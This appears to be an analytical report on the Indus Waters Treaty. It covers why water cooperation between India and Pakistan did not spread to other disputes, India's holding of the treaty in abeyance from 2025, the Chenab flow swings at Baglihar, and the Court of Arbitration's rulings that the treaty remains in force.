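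But nothing in the wording of Article XI stops a prime minister from telling voters that the other side keeps its word on water, or from proposing a similar commission for another issue. If leaders rarely tried, the better explanation is that they did not want to. Nehru and Liaquat Ali Khan had both insisted on separating water from Kashmir nine years before the treaty was signed, so keeping the two issues apart was a condition of any agreement.

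### Kashmir and militancy

A simpler explanation is that the dispute over Kashmir did far more damage to relations than cooperation over water could repair. Pakistan sent fighters across the ceasefire line less than five years after the treaty was signed. An armed insurgency began in Indian-held Kashmir in 1989, and Pakistan supported many of the fighters. In February 1999 the two prime ministers met in Lahore and promised to step up their efforts to settle Kashmir, but that spring India discovered Pakistani troops in the mountains near Kargil. Secret talks held from 2004 to 2007 stalled when Musharraf's hold on power weakened, and India broke off the public talks after gunmen from Pakistan attacked Mumbai in November 2008.

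The engineers do not seem to have come to trust each other much, at least in recent years. Pradeep Kumar Saxena, a former Indian commissioner, writes in *The Indus waters treaty* that Pakistan learned that "obstruction pays and cooperation costs". His Pakistani counterpart, Syed Muhammad Mehar Ali Shah, had his own complaints about India. Both men were defending their governments, and both wrote or spoke when relations were bad. Still, functionalists expect regular contact to change people's views, and these two had more of it than almost anyone.

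This explanation fits the failure on Kashmir and most failures in other fields. It fits groundwater less well, because the two governments could have taken that up in a calmer period and did not. The lack of shared tasks and interests seems to explain that failure better.

### Objections in Indian-administered Kashmir

Many people in Indian-administered Kashmir resent the treaty because it gave Pakistan most of the benefit of rivers that run through their valleys. In the Kashmir Times' *Forgotten Stakeholder*, a former president of the Kashmir Chamber of Commerce and Industry objects that Kashmiris had no part in the negotiations. Even the state government, then led by Bakshi Ghulam Mohammad, was not a party to them.

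The complaint became official on 3 April 2002, when the state's legislative assembly called for a review of the treaty and for compensation, according to Frontline's *A treaty questioned* (2002). Members who rarely agreed spoke against the treaty, including Hindu nationalists, communists and the National Conference, the largest Kashmiri party. Dialogue Earth describes the resolution as a demand to end the treaty, but Frontline's report was written within weeks of the vote and is probably more reliable. The state's upper house also called for a review in March 2003, and the Indian government quoted that call to parliament in the Rajya Sabha's *Indus Water Treaty* (2003).

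In Rediff's *Can't scrap Indus Water Treaty* (2003), the state's chief minister, Mufti Mohammed Sayeed, agrees with the spirit of a motion to scrap the treaty but says India's international obligations make that impossible. Kashmiri business leaders took a similar line. Their chamber's delegation asked Manmohan Singh in 2005, and again in 2007, for compensation from Delhi and the transfer of hydroelectric plants to the state. By 2009 the language was harsher, and a National Conference politician called the treaty "a sign of slavery", according to Scroll.

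The state government put its losses at 60 billion rupees a year in 2002, about $1.2 billion at the time. Thakkar reports a similar figure in *Indus Water Treaty hit J&K growth*, 65 billion, from a research programme run by the International Water Management Institute and an Indian charitable trust. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about what India would have built without the treaty, and India has not built everything the treaty allows. For example, it has notified Pakistan of only one storage dam.

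In Kashmir Life's *Rightwing Gibberish Intended to Appease BJP*, Kashmiri politician Sajad Lone considers the treaty unfair, but he also blames the governments that have run Jammu and Kashmir. By his account, the region has developed less than 20% of its hydroelectric potential. NHPC, a power company owned by the Indian government, owns most of what has been developed, and the region has to import electricity.

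Omar Abdullah, the chief minister whom Lone was attacking, has a sound argument that more storage would help in winter. Run-of-river plants generate least when the rivers are low, which is when Kashmiris most need heating and light. He also says, in ThePrint's *‘Our blood has been sucked’* (2026), that the treaty kept Kashmiris from drawing drinking water from the Chenab. That claim is weaker, because the treaty expressly permits India to take water from the Western rivers for household use.

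Kashmiri objections cannot explain why cooperation failed to spread in the treaty's first forty years, when they were muted and Delhi could ignore them. They matter more to any future peace, which would have to work in Kashmir, where the treaty has few defenders. Lilienthal hoped the agreement would ease the Kashmir dispute, but it has become part of that dispute by giving Indian politicians an argument against Pakistan's claim to care about Kashmiris. Abdullah told reporters in August 2026 that Pakistani sympathy disappears when the subject is water.

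### Cooperation and conflict at the same time

Zeitoun and Mirumachi (2008) argue in *Transboundary water interaction I* that most countries that share a river cooperate and quarrel over it at the same time. They therefore rate cooperation and conflict separately, on a grid that Mirumachi designed. They consider it misleading to place relations between countries on a single line from war to cooperation, as much writing on shared rivers does. One widely used scale of this kind runs from −7 for a declaration of war to +7 for two countries voluntarily becoming one.

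The grid has five levels of cooperation and four of conflict. At the lowest level of cooperation, the two sides confront the issue without working together on it. The higher levels are ad hoc, technical, "risk-averting" and "risk-taking" cooperation. At the lowest level of conflict, water is not a political issue. Above that, it is an ordinary political issue, then a security issue that leaders describe as a matter of survival, and finally a cause of violence.

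Zeitoun and Mirumachi use the Nile as their example. Egypt and Sudan signed a treaty in 1959 that gave Egypt about three-quarters of the water they divided, and they cooperated more closely for some years. Then civil war in Sudan and an attempt to assassinate Egypt's president wrecked relations until 1999. The two governments have since taken a common position on the Nile, largely against the countries upstream. Their growing cooperation did not address Ethiopia's complaint that it had no share of the water.

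The paper does not plot the Indus, but the treaty's history fits the grid well. From 1970 India and Pakistan had technical cooperation and an ordinary political quarrel over dams. As India built more plants on the Western rivers, the quarrel came closer to being a security issue, while the technical cooperation changed little. Someone who counted only the commission's meetings would have missed most of this shift. By August 2026 Shehbaz Sharif, Pakistan's prime minister, was calling every drop of water a "red line".

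This shift towards security helps explain why cooperation later shrank, since a concession on a spillway gate is harder to make when voters think the country's survival depends on it. Some scholars also use the shift to explain why cooperation did not spread, but the timing is wrong for most of the treaty's life. Water was already a matter of survival for Pakistan in 1948. The treaty made it less of one for several decades, but cooperation did not grow then either.

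Zeitoun and Mirumachi also classify dealings over rivers as negative, neutral or positive, according to their effect on wider relations, and they consider most forms of cooperation neutral. The Indus commission seems to fit that category. They warn that some cooperation can prolong a conflict by drawing attention away from its causes. At a water conference in 2006, a Bangladeshi representative pleaded for more cooperation with India on data and projects, and the Indian representative replied, "but, we are cooperating". This was true, since India was sharing some data, but it avoided the dispute over how to divide the Ganges.

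The treaty may have had a similar effect on Kashmir. By making Pakistan's water supply more secure while the territorial dispute continued, it may have made the stalemate easier to live with and given both governments less reason to end it. Lilienthal expected the opposite. The grid cannot test this possibility, because it describes relations without explaining them and depends on the judgement of whoever plots them.

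Researchers still use the idea that cooperation and conflict coexist. *Conflictual Cooperation in Transboundary Waters* (Safaee, Bilgen and Morid, 2026) applies it to the Euphrates and Tigris and finds that cooperation and conflict there rise and fall in cycles.

### Do agreements on rivers improve relations elsewhere?

The Indus is one case, and the treaty's failure to bring peace might be bad luck, so several researchers have looked for a pattern across many countries. Ide's *Does environmental peacemaking between states work?* examines agreements on water and nature conservation that usually had no more than four signatories and contained concrete provisions for exchange and cooperation. According to Ide's *Environmental Peacemaking and Environmental Peacebuilding in International Politics*, the data cover 3,164 dyad-years (one pair of states in one year) between 1946 and 2010. Two rival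 states were significantly more likely to reconcile in the five years after they concluded such an agreement.

Ide then compared 20 cases more closely and studied six in detail, and found a much more modest effect. The agreements helped to speed up or secure a reconciliation that had already begun, but had no effect where none had begun. Even where they helped, they were usually not the main cause of the reconciliation. They worked best where both states were politically stable, paid a lot of attention to the environment and had cooperated on it before.

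By this account, the Indus Waters Treaty was unlikely to lead to a wider peace. India and Pakistan were not reconciling when they signed it in 1960, and Pakistan had been under military rule since 1958. In Ide's statistics, the effect is strongest in the first five years after an agreement, but the two countries were at war by 1965.

Governments can sign an agreement and then ignore it, so Ide and Detges (2018), in *International Water Cooperation and Environmental Peacemaking*, instead counted friendly dealings over water between states that shared a river basin from 1956 to 2006. These included supportive statements, scientific exchanges and economic help. They checked whether each pair of states moved up a five-step scale from severe rivalry to a security community, whose members no longer expect to fight one another. Pairs with more of these dealings over the previous ten years were more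 likely to move up. The pattern was less reliable over five years.

For pairs in intense conflict, the correlation was still positive but no longer statistically significant. Detges and Ide (2019), in *International Water Cooperation Opens the Door to Peacemaking*, conclude that the effect does not apply to states with tense relations. This is a little too strong, since there may have been too few cases to detect an effect. But the result doesn't support the hope that water cooperation can turn bitter enemies into friends.

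Better relations may also lead to cooperation over water, because water is an easier subject than borders and governments that have already decided to improve relations may begin with it. Detges and Ide suspect that cooperation is partly a cause of better relations and partly a sign of them. Turkey and Syria are a good example of cooperation as a sign. When their leaders chose to mend relations in the early 2000s, they planned a "Friendship Dam" on the Orontes to show that they meant it, and work on flood prevention led to shared hydroelectric projects. The Syrian civil war ended all this after 2011.

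Israel and Jordan support Lilienthal's argument better than India and Pakistan do. Their officials built some trust over water in the 1980s, and in the peace talks of the 1990s negotiators turned to water when other subjects were stuck. But unlike India and Pakistan, both governments wanted a peace treaty by then. India and Pakistan had a comparable opening in 2004, but because the rivers had been divided between them, they had no joint project to point to as a success, and their best-known dealings over water were the disputes over Baglihar and Tulbul.

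*Signing River Treaties* (Brochmann, 2012) examined all the world's international river basins from 1948 to 1999 and found that pairs of countries cooperated more over water after signing a treaty. It measured only cooperation over water, so it doesn't show whether treaties promote peace in general.

In *Water Management in the Middle East and North Africa*, a smaller study of 1,679 dyad-years, Brochmann found that both cooperation and conflict over water were more likely in the year after countries signed a treaty. She calls this alarming for the region, but it may simply mean that countries sign treaties when they are already arguing about a river. She also found that cooperation did not seem to increase as a treaty got older, which is closer to what happened on the Indus.

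In *Do treaties matter?*, Dinar, Katz and colleagues (2019) used records of events between pairs of countries from 1948 to 2008. They found only limited evidence that having a treaty increases cooperation, and none that treaties reduce conflict. The number of treaties mattered more than whether a pair had one. Pairs that had signed several cooperated more, perhaps because later treaties corrected the faults of earlier ones. India and Pakistan have one main treaty for the Indus and have never amended it.

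The quality of the officials may also matter. *International agreement design and the moderating role of domestic bureaucratic quality* (Karreth and Tir, 2018) found that river treaties with strong institutions do much less for cooperation where civil servants are weak or too dependent on their governments. The Indus commissioners were competent engineers but had little independence. They could not take on a new task such as groundwater unless both governments wanted them to.

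### A war that did not happen

Defenders of the treaty can reply that wider peace is the wrong benefit to look for. The treaty may have removed one cause of war between India and Pakistan, even though it did nothing about the others. Such a success would be hard to notice, because it would consist of a war that never took place.

The danger that India would cut off Pakistan's water was real before 1960, as the canal closures of 1948 had shown, and it remained so afterwards. In 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the general who oversaw Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, told two visiting Italian physicists that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India tried to strangle its economy. Their report gave stopping the waters of the Indus as an example. India had not done so in any of the crises since the treaty was signed.

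The statistical evidence on this is mixed. In *Weathering climate change*, Tir and Stinnett (2012) studied river treaties signed since 1950 and found that scarce water raises the risk of conflict, while treaties with strong institutions reduce it. These institutions include arrangements for monitoring, settling disputes, enforcement and delegating tasks to international bodies. The Indus Waters Treaty has most of these, though its enforcement is weak. Dinar and colleagues found no such reduction, but they looked at whether countries had treaties and how many, so a well-designed treaty might still reduce the risk.

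In *Shared Rivers and Conflict*, Brochmann and Gleditsch (2012) use better data and controls to argue that the link three earlier studies found between shared rivers and low-level conflict between states is spurious. If rivers are seldom the cause of fighting, settling a dispute over one by treaty will usually not prevent it.

The Indus may be an exception. In Science Norway's *Not more conflicts where rivers draw the line*, Brochmann says that conflict over a river is much more likely when the stronger country is upstream, as India is. But Turkey is upstream of Syria and Iraq and stronger than either, and it has not fought a war with either of them over water, even though the three have never agreed on a treaty for the whole Euphrates and Tigris basin.

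Government archives could provide better evidence. If Pakistani war plans from the 1950s treated the canal headworks at Ferozepur and Madhopur as objectives because of the water, and later plans did not, that would strongly suggest that the treaty mattered. Cabinet papers from 1971, 1999 and 2002 could show whether Indian ministers considered stopping the rivers and, if so, whether the treaty or the lack of dams held them back. Comparing the Indus with other dry basins where a strong upstream state faces a hostile neighbour would also help, but there are too few of them to draw many firm statistical conclusions.

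India's refusal to carry out the treaty since April 2025 is another test of whether the treaty had been suppressing a cause of war. If it had, water should now play a larger part in crises between the two countries. Sharif's warning of a "direct response" to any threat to Pakistan's supply fits that prediction, but India stopped cooperating during a wider confrontation, when Pakistani leaders had many reasons to issue threats. Stronger evidence would be Pakistani military moves that followed changes in the rivers, such as the short restrictions on flow that Chatham House reports at Baglihar and Kishenganga, without any other provocation.

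## Why did India put the treaty in abeyance in 2025, and what stopped?

Nehru had insisted that the rivers had nothing to do with India's other disputes with Pakistan. Narendra Modi, prime minister since 2014, linked the two after gunmen killed 19 soldiers at an army base in Uri, in Indian-held Kashmir, on 18 September 2016. India blamed a militant group based in Pakistan. Eight days after the attack, Modi met officials to review the treaty and, according to Indian newspapers, told them that "blood and water can't flow together".

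India's actual response was much milder. It put off the next meeting of the Permanent Indus Commission and made plans to use more of the water it was already entitled to take from the Western rivers. The commissioners met again the following March. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 paramilitary police at Pulwama, also in Kashmir. Nitin Gadkari, India's water minister, then announced that India would stop its unused share of the Eastern rivers from flowing into Pakistan. India had been free to keep that water since 1970 and only needed to finish the dams. So India's main threats after both attacks were to do things the treaty allowed.

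### Two requests for a new treaty

India's first formal request to change the treaty was about dams. On 25 January 2023, two days before the Court of Arbitration first met, India sent Pakistan a notice under Article XII asking for talks within 90 days. It complained that Pakistan had been intransigent over Kishenganga and Ratle and had pushed the two disputes into parallel proceedings. In a second notice, on 30 August 2024, India asked to review the whole treaty on the grounds that circumstances had changed since 1960. Among the changes, it cited population growth, the need for clean energy and cross-border terrorism.

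India says Pakistan refused to negotiate, but Pakistan (2025), in a submission to the Court of Arbitration, maintains that it was willing to talk within the Permanent Indus Commission and had asked India to explain its concerns. Both accounts are partly right. Pakistan did reply, but the commissioners cannot amend the treaty, so Pakistan was not offering to renegotiate it. It had little reason to, since almost any change India wanted would have left Pakistan worse off.

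### From Pahalgam to the ceasefire

On 22 April 2025 gunmen attacked tourists near Pahalgam, in Indian-held Kashmir, and killed 25 Indians and a Nepali. *After Pahalgam* (Ranjan, 2025) identifies the attackers as members of The Resistance Front, an offshoot of the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba. Pakistan condemned the attack and denied involvement, and its prime minister offered to join a neutral investigation. In July the United States listed The Resistance Front as a terrorist organisation and called it a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba. The listing supports India's account of who carried out the attack, but doesn't show that the Pakistani state ordered it.

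Modi's cabinet committee on security decided on five measures on 23 April, which NDTV's *Decisions Taken At Cabinet Committee On Security Meet* (2025) gives in full. India put the treaty in abeyance until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" ended its support for cross-border terrorism. It also closed the land crossing at Attari, cancelled one class of visa, expelled Pakistan's military advisers and cut the staff of each high commission from 55 to 30.

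The next day Debashree Mukherjee, the top civil servant in India's water ministry, wrote to her Pakistani counterpart. The Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025) reproduces her letter. She began with India's requests to modify the treaty and the changes in population and energy needs behind them. She then accused Pakistan of "sustained cross border terrorism", which she said had stopped India from fully using its rights on the rivers. She also accused it of breaching the treaty by refusing to negotiate. She did not mention Pahalgam or repeat the cabinet's condition.

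India had therefore given two accounts of what it wanted. According to the cabinet's statement, India would restore the treaty if Pakistan ended its support for militants. According to the letter, India also wanted different terms, and it was unclear whether it would restore the old treaty even if the attacks stopped. Pakistan told the court that India was using the attack to force a renegotiation. Renegotiation was probably not India's only aim, because Modi had linked water to militancy more than six years before India first asked for new terms. But the attack cannot be the whole reason either, since India had already been asking for new terms for two years when it happened.

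Pakistan's National Security Committee responded on 24 April that it would treat any attempt to stop or divert Pakistan's water as "an Act of War", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Transcript of the Weekly Press Briefing by the Spokesperson* (2025). The committee also threatened to hold all agreements with India in abeyance, including the Simla accord that followed the 1971 war. On 8 May Pakistan's water ministry sent Mukherjee a formal reply, rejecting abeyance and inviting India to take its complaints through the treaty's procedures. Pakistan offered to help set up a court quickly to hear them. By 11 June it had received no answer.

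By then India had launched strikes on Pakistan on the night of 6 May, Pakistan had retaliated, and the two countries had agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May. Pakistan says Indian shelling damaged its Neelum-Jhelum plant. After the seven-week war of 1965, both governments kept arguing under the treaty, and within months India proposed a meeting of the commissioners. In 2025 India stopped carrying out the treaty two weeks before the fighting and did not resume after the ceasefire. Republic World's *Indus Water Treaty Will Remain In Abeyance Until Pak Irrevocably Renounces Support* (2025) reports that Modi repeated in an address to the nation on 12 May that water and blood cannot flow together.

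### What had already stopped

In June 2025 India's foreign ministry said that while the treaty was in abeyance, India was "no longer bound to perform any of its obligations". In practice, these obligations are to exchange river data, give notice of new works, meet in the commission and allow inspections. India has also stopped taking part in the Neutral Expert's proceedings, which it had requested.

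Much of this cooperation had lapsed earlier. Syed Muhammad Mehar Ali Shah, Pakistan's commissioner, complained in a letter to his Indian counterpart on 27 May 2025 of a history of non-cooperation, in which India had held no meetings, sent no regular data or advance flood information, and denied Pakistan its tours of inspection. He had asked for a meeting in March, before the Pahalgam attack. The last publicly reported meeting was in Delhi in May 2022, and Shah had already testified that inspections ended in 2019. India has not given the court its own account of these years. But if Shah is even roughly right, India had little routine cooperation left to end in April 2025.

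The formal change still mattered. Before it, Pakistan could complain about a late notice or a missed meeting, and India usually defended its conduct by citing the treaty. After April 2025, India no longer accepted that it owed Pakistan an explanation.

The loss of flood information was serious because heavy monsoon rain hit both countries that summer. On 24 August 2025 India warned Pakistan of a possible flood on the Tawi, a tributary of the Chenab. It sent the warning through its high commission in Islamabad instead of the Permanent Indus Commission, and called it a humanitarian gesture. Floods then forced huge numbers of people in Pakistani Punjab from their homes. Ahsan Iqbal, Pakistan's planning minister, said Pakistan could have reduced the damage if the treaty had been working. This is plausible, since even a few hours' notice of a large release of water helps people get out. But nobody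 seems to have measured how much difference better data would have made, and a flood of that size would have done great damage anyway.

### Four days on the Chenab

The best evidence of an effect on the rivers comes from Merala, where Pakistan measures the Chenab every hour. Shah's letter gives these figures for the first days of May 2025, in cubic feet a second:

| Chenab at Merala | Average flow | Average for the same hours, 2015–2024 | Extreme reading |
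|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours to the evening of 1 May | 24,691 | 23,644 | none unusual |
| Next 59 hours | 41,824 | 22,886 | 78,276 (highest) |
| Next 38 hours | 5,882 | 22,134 | 1,527 (lowest) |

The high was 54% above anything recorded in those hours over the previous ten years, and the low was 84% below the previous minimum. Satellite data showed very little rain. Shah concluded that India had emptied a reservoir upstream and refilled it, most likely at Baglihar.

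The volumes fit this. About 114 million cubic metres more water than the ten-year average passed Merala in the 59 hours, and about 63 million less in the next 38. Raymond Lafitte had allowed Baglihar a working pool of only 32.56 million cubic metres, so India would probably have had to use dead storage too to produce a swing that large, as it would when flushing out silt. Pakistan also recorded more sediment in the high water.

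These measurements are Pakistan's own, from a document written to win a legal case, and Pakistan had no Indian readings to compare them with. But Modi broadly confirmed Pakistan's account in a speech in Gujarat on 27 May, saying that India had "started cleaning by opening the dam a little bit" and that even this had caused flooding in Pakistan. Indian newspapers reported that India had flushed both Baglihar and Salal and planned to do so every month. Lafitte had advised India to flush Baglihar in the monsoon, when a full river refills the pool quickly, but India did it in early May, before the monsoon and while Pakistani farmers were sowing.

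It is harder to tell whether India broke the treaty's daily limits on releases, because those limits depend on the flow into the reservoir, which only India measures. Still, a natural cause seems unlikely to explain a drop to about a quarter of the usual flow, and Pakistan says it saw a similar but sharper swing at the end of May.

Pakistan received more water than usual over the four days, but it came in a surge without warning, followed by a day and a half of very low flow. India can now disrupt sowing or endanger people on the riverbank this way, but it cannot dry out Punjab. Pakistan has published no figures for crop losses from the episode.

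### What India cannot do yet

India doesn't have the large reservoirs it would need to hold back the Western rivers for longer. Shah put Baglihar's controllable storage at about 168,000 acre-feet. Even if India could use all of it, the Chenab would fill it in less than four days at its usual early May flow. In winter, when the river is at its lowest, the working pool alone could hold about three days of flow.

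Indian analysts say much the same. Uttam Kumar Sinha, of a defence research institute in Delhi, says India "cannot simply 'turn off' the western rivers" because large storage and diversion works would take years or decades (Krishnan, 2026, *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters*). *17 months after abeyance* (Hindustan Times, 2026) finds that India can use little more of the water until it builds reservoirs. Abeyance has given India more freedom in how it builds and operates its plants, according to *India-Pakistan Water Row* (Vatsa, 2026). It can flush silt when it likes and start work on a dam without first sending Pakistan the design.

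Of India's plans since 2025, the most serious for Pakistan is probably a tunnel from the Chenab to the Beas. The treaty restricts India's use of the Chenab almost entirely to the river's own basin, but lets India use the Beas however it likes. Pakistan would therefore permanently lose any water sent through the tunnel, unlike water that passes through a run-of-river plant. Indian newspapers have also reported a plan to double the length of the Ranbir Canal, which irrigates land around Jammu, and divert about 20% of the Chenab's flow through it.

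India plans to flush out the silt that has built up at Salal since it plugged the low outlets there under the 1978 agreement. This would not reduce the water Pakistan gets over a year, but it could send a lot of mud downstream and restore some of the storage India gave up. In June 2026, Pakistan accused India of seeking to "weaponise water" with the tunnel and the flushing. India's foreign ministry replied only that the treaty was in abeyance, IANS's *Indus Water Treaty remains in abeyance over Pakistan’s support for cross-border terrorism* (2026) reports.

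New hydroelectric plants matter more together than separately. Pakistan's lawyers quote an estimate by John Briscoe, an engineer and former senior water adviser at the World Bank, that India could hold back about a month of the Chenab's low-season flow once it had built all its planned plants on the river. That would give India far more power over Pakistan's planting season than it has now, even without a large storage dam.

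### No talks by the end of 2026

Abeyance had not led to negotiations by late 2026, and Pakistan mostly turned to outsiders. It wrote to the UN Security Council in June about India's conduct, and again in September after the Court of Arbitration ruled on 31 August that the treaty remains in force. Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) reports that India dismissed both letters. Bhutta's *Hague court upends India's IWT move* (2026) reports that the court also ordered India to halt some of the works at Ratle, and India rejected that order too.

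Pakistani ministers kept up their threats. In June Musadik Malik, the climate minister, said Pakistan would "cut off" any hand that tried to take its water. In July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Indus Treaty Frozen Till Terror Ends*, the defence minister warned of escalation. India repeated its condition and said Pakistan had shown no commitment to ending its support for terrorism.

Malik then came to Delhi for a forum of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional body to which both countries belong. India was the host and had invited every member. He was perhaps the first Pakistani minister India had invited to an event there since the fighting of May 2025. On the day he arrived, 20 November 2026, the Indian foreign ministry's spokesperson said there was "absolutely no change" in India's position on the treaty, according to The New Indian Express' *MEA says Indus Waters Treaty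 stance unchanged* (2026). Two days later, reporters asked Malik about his threat. He avoided the question but said he would discuss the treaty if India invited him to, as The New Indian Express' *Pak minister seeks India's invitation for talks on Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reports. There is no sign that India has invited him to talks.

Malik's offer was friendlier than his words in June, but it was not much of a concession, because Pakistan had been saying since before the Pahalgam attack that it was open to discussing India's concerns.

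### The arguments for and against pressure

Indian officials argue that the treaty protected Pakistan from the consequences of supporting militants. Parvathaneni Harish, India's ambassador to the UN, told a meeting there in May 2025 that militant attacks had killed more than 20,000 Indians in four decades. Pakistan kept receiving water under the treaty throughout that time, and its engineers could inspect Indian dams for most of that time. In the officials' view, cooperation that continues whatever Pakistan does gives it no reason to stop supporting militants.

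India also had few other ways to respond. Trade had nearly ended in 2019, and the two countries had withdrawn their high commissioners that year. Air strikes kill people and could escalate between two nuclear powers. Abeyance caused no immediate deaths, and India could resume most of its duties at once. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian high commissioner to Pakistan, told Krishnan that abeyance gives India "a new point of leverage" over Pakistan on terrorism. Slow construction may help, because it gives Pakistan years to change course before losing much water.

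India had a real complaint about the treaty's terms. Its modern dams had to follow design rules from 1960, and Pakistan, which benefited from those rules, could veto any change to them. Harish added that some old dams had become unsafe and that Pakistan had blocked changes to them. A government in that position may reasonably conclude that only pressure will bring the other side to negotiate.

The main weakness of this policy is that Pakistan cannot tell what would end it, and pressure works better when the other side believes that giving way will bring relief. India has not said which acts, such as closing particular camps or prosecuting particular people, would count as giving up support for terrorism "credibly and irrevocably". Pakistan denies giving any support, so it cannot easily announce that it has stopped. Bisaria also said that "the treaty will not be revived in its present form".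 If that is India's position, Pakistan could crack down on every militant group in the country and still not get the treaty back.

It may also hurt the wrong people. Farmers in Punjab and Sindh would lose water first, while the generals who have the most influence over Pakistan's policy on militants would gain a popular reason to confront India. The risk of war grows as India builds diversion works, since Pakistan has said it would fight over a diversion and has an incentive to act before the works are finished. India will also find it harder to object if China, its upstream neighbour on the Brahmaputra, one day holds back data or water over an unrelated dispute.

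The effects abroad seem modest so far. Ayesha Siddiqa, a Pakistani defence analyst, told Krishnan that the August ruling gives Pakistan "a moral edge", and Sinha told Business Standard that sympathy can bring Pakistan aid and powerful friends. Shanthie Mariet D'Souza, an Indian analyst, thinks the ruling changes nothing material for India, which seems right in the short term.

By India's own account, the pressure had not changed Pakistan's behaviour on militancy by July 2026. It still could, and it might have deterred attacks that nobody can count. But abeyance looks harder to justify as a way to stop terrorism than as a way to get a new treaty, and India has little evidence of progress towards a new treaty beyond Malik's remark.

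### Which condition had changed?

Most of India's reasons for keeping to the treaty in 1965 had disappeared long before 2025. India had secured the Eastern rivers, and it had little reason to worry about the World Bank. The Bank's president, Ajay Banga, met Modi on 8 May 2025. He said publicly that the treaty has no provision for suspension, but that the Bank's only role was as a facilitator. India already had the Eastern rivers and little to worry about from the Bank during the standoff of 2001 and 2002, but it kept the treaty then.

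The biggest change after 2002 was that the treaty had begun to constrain India's dam building. In 2002 India had few dams on the Western rivers, and no expert or court had ruled on any of them. By 2025 it had dozens of plants planned or under construction, but it faced a general ban on flushing silt at new ones, and a court that had rejected all its objections was about to rule on every future design. This explains why India already wanted new terms before the Pahalgam attack, and why meeting the terrorism condition alone probably would not satisfy it.

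India also had fewer other ties left to cut in April 2025 than in December 2001, when it had many and could keep the treaty in reserve for a worse crisis. The other four measures it took in 2025 were small by comparison, and a government that had promised since 2016 to link water-sharing to bloodshed would have found it hard to leave the treaty out.

Finally, India could now take visible action on the rivers, if only by emptying and refilling a reservoir. Within two weeks of the cabinet's decision, it apparently did so at Baglihar, a hydropower plant that was still under construction in 2002.

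These changes made a break more likely but did not determine when it would come or how long it would last. South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security, pointed out in 2025 that India and Pakistan had often quietly resumed exchanging data and inspecting dams after crises. Nineteen months after the cabinet's decision, they had not done so.

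## Is the treaty still in force, and can anyone enforce it?

The treaty is almost certainly still in force legally, but nobody can make India comply with it. Ali (2026) calls this a paradox in *Beyond abeyance*, though it is a fairly ordinary one between states, since an international court can rule on a government's obligations but has no police to enforce its rulings.

India has made its legal position hard to judge by saying the treaty is in "abeyance". International law has rules for suspending or ending a treaty, but does not use that term. The Court of Arbitration noted in 2025 that India had never claimed to be suspending the treaty and had cited none of the rules that might excuse it. Pakistan called this "destructive ambiguity". Völkerrechtsblog's *India, the Indus Waters Treaty and the Limits of Good Faith* describes India's position as "informal non-performance", a way for a state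 to show that it is unhappy with a treaty without openly breaking it. That label might better fit a late report or a postponed meeting, because India says it no longer has any obligations under the treaty. Without a legal ground for that claim, India is in breach.

### What the court decided in June 2025

The Court of Arbitration first considered abeyance in a supplemental award of 27 June 2025. It had to decide only whether it could continue with Pakistan's case over Kishenganga and Ratle, and it ruled unanimously that it could. International courts assess their jurisdiction as of the day a case begins, which here was 19 August 2016, and later events do not remove it. Otherwise a government that expected to lose could end the case by renouncing the treaty.

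The court relied partly on an earlier dispute between India and Pakistan. In 1971 hijackers took an Indian airliner to Lahore, and India closed its airspace to Pakistani aircraft. Pakistan complained to the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization. India replied that the council had no authority because the aviation treaties no longer operated between the two countries. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1972. If a state could disable a treaty's dispute clause by announcing that the treaty had lapsed, nobody could use the clause to test the announcement. The arbitrators applied the same rule to the case before Michel Lino, the Neutral Expert, which India could not end alone even though it had asked for him.

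The court expressly left open what India meant by abeyance and whether anything could justify it. Several Pakistani newspapers reported that it had decided more. Dawn's *Govt hails Hague court’s award saying India must ‘let flow’ waters* says the June award held that India could not unilaterally put the treaty in abeyance, and Dawn's *The Hague court delivers major blow to India’s IWT suspension* presents the award as a defeat for the suspension. The Express Tribune's editorial *The Hague vindication* (2025) says the court found that the threat of India using water as a weapon was "not hypothetical", but in the award that is a summary of Pakistan's argument.

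The court did write that the treaty's text contains no right to suspend it unilaterally, which may explain the confusion. But general international law provides grounds for suspending a treaty even when its text doesn't, and the court had not examined those grounds. Pratap (2026), in *The Indus Waters Treaty Arbitration between India and Pakistan*, also reads the June award as limited to the court's competence.

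In March 2026, while seeking limits on construction at Ratle, Pakistan also asked the court to rule on whether the treaty was still in force. Pakistan argued that the court could hardly order India to comply with a treaty that might no longer be in force, according to *Pakistan Wins Indus Waters Battle at The Hague* (Hussain, 2026). Only Pakistan attended the three-day hearing, which ended on 28 April (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing*, 2026). On 31 August the five arbitrators unanimously found the treaty fully in force. *Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) orders India to honor water-sharing agreement* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that they held "abeyance" could only mean that India had suspended or terminated the treaty on its own.

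ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) gives the most detailed press account of the arbitrators' reasoning. India had sent no arguments, so the arbitrators collected its reasons from official letters and public statements and tested each one. They also considered defences India had never raised.

### Does the Vienna Convention apply?

The usual rules on ending a treaty come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. India never joined the convention, Pakistan signed but did not ratify it, and it covers only treaties made after it came into force in 1980, so it does not directly bind either country in this dispute.

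Much of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties binds India and Pakistan anyway as custom, meaning rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law. Such rules bind even states that have not signed a treaty containing them. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that the Convention's articles on breach and changed circumstances reflect custom in many respects. Annexure G of the Indus Waters Treaty lets a Court of Arbitration apply custom where necessary.

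The 1997 case is also the closest precedent for the Indus. Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its part and in 1992 declared the treaty over, while Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river onto its own territory. The court ruled that both had acted unlawfully and that the treaty was still in force.

India's defenders accept that customary law applies. A legal analysis printed in the Bhutanese newspaper Kuensel (2026) and posted on the Indian embassy's website notes that neither country is a party to the Convention, but it still relies on the Convention's article on breach and concludes that customary law entitles India to hold the treaty in abeyance.

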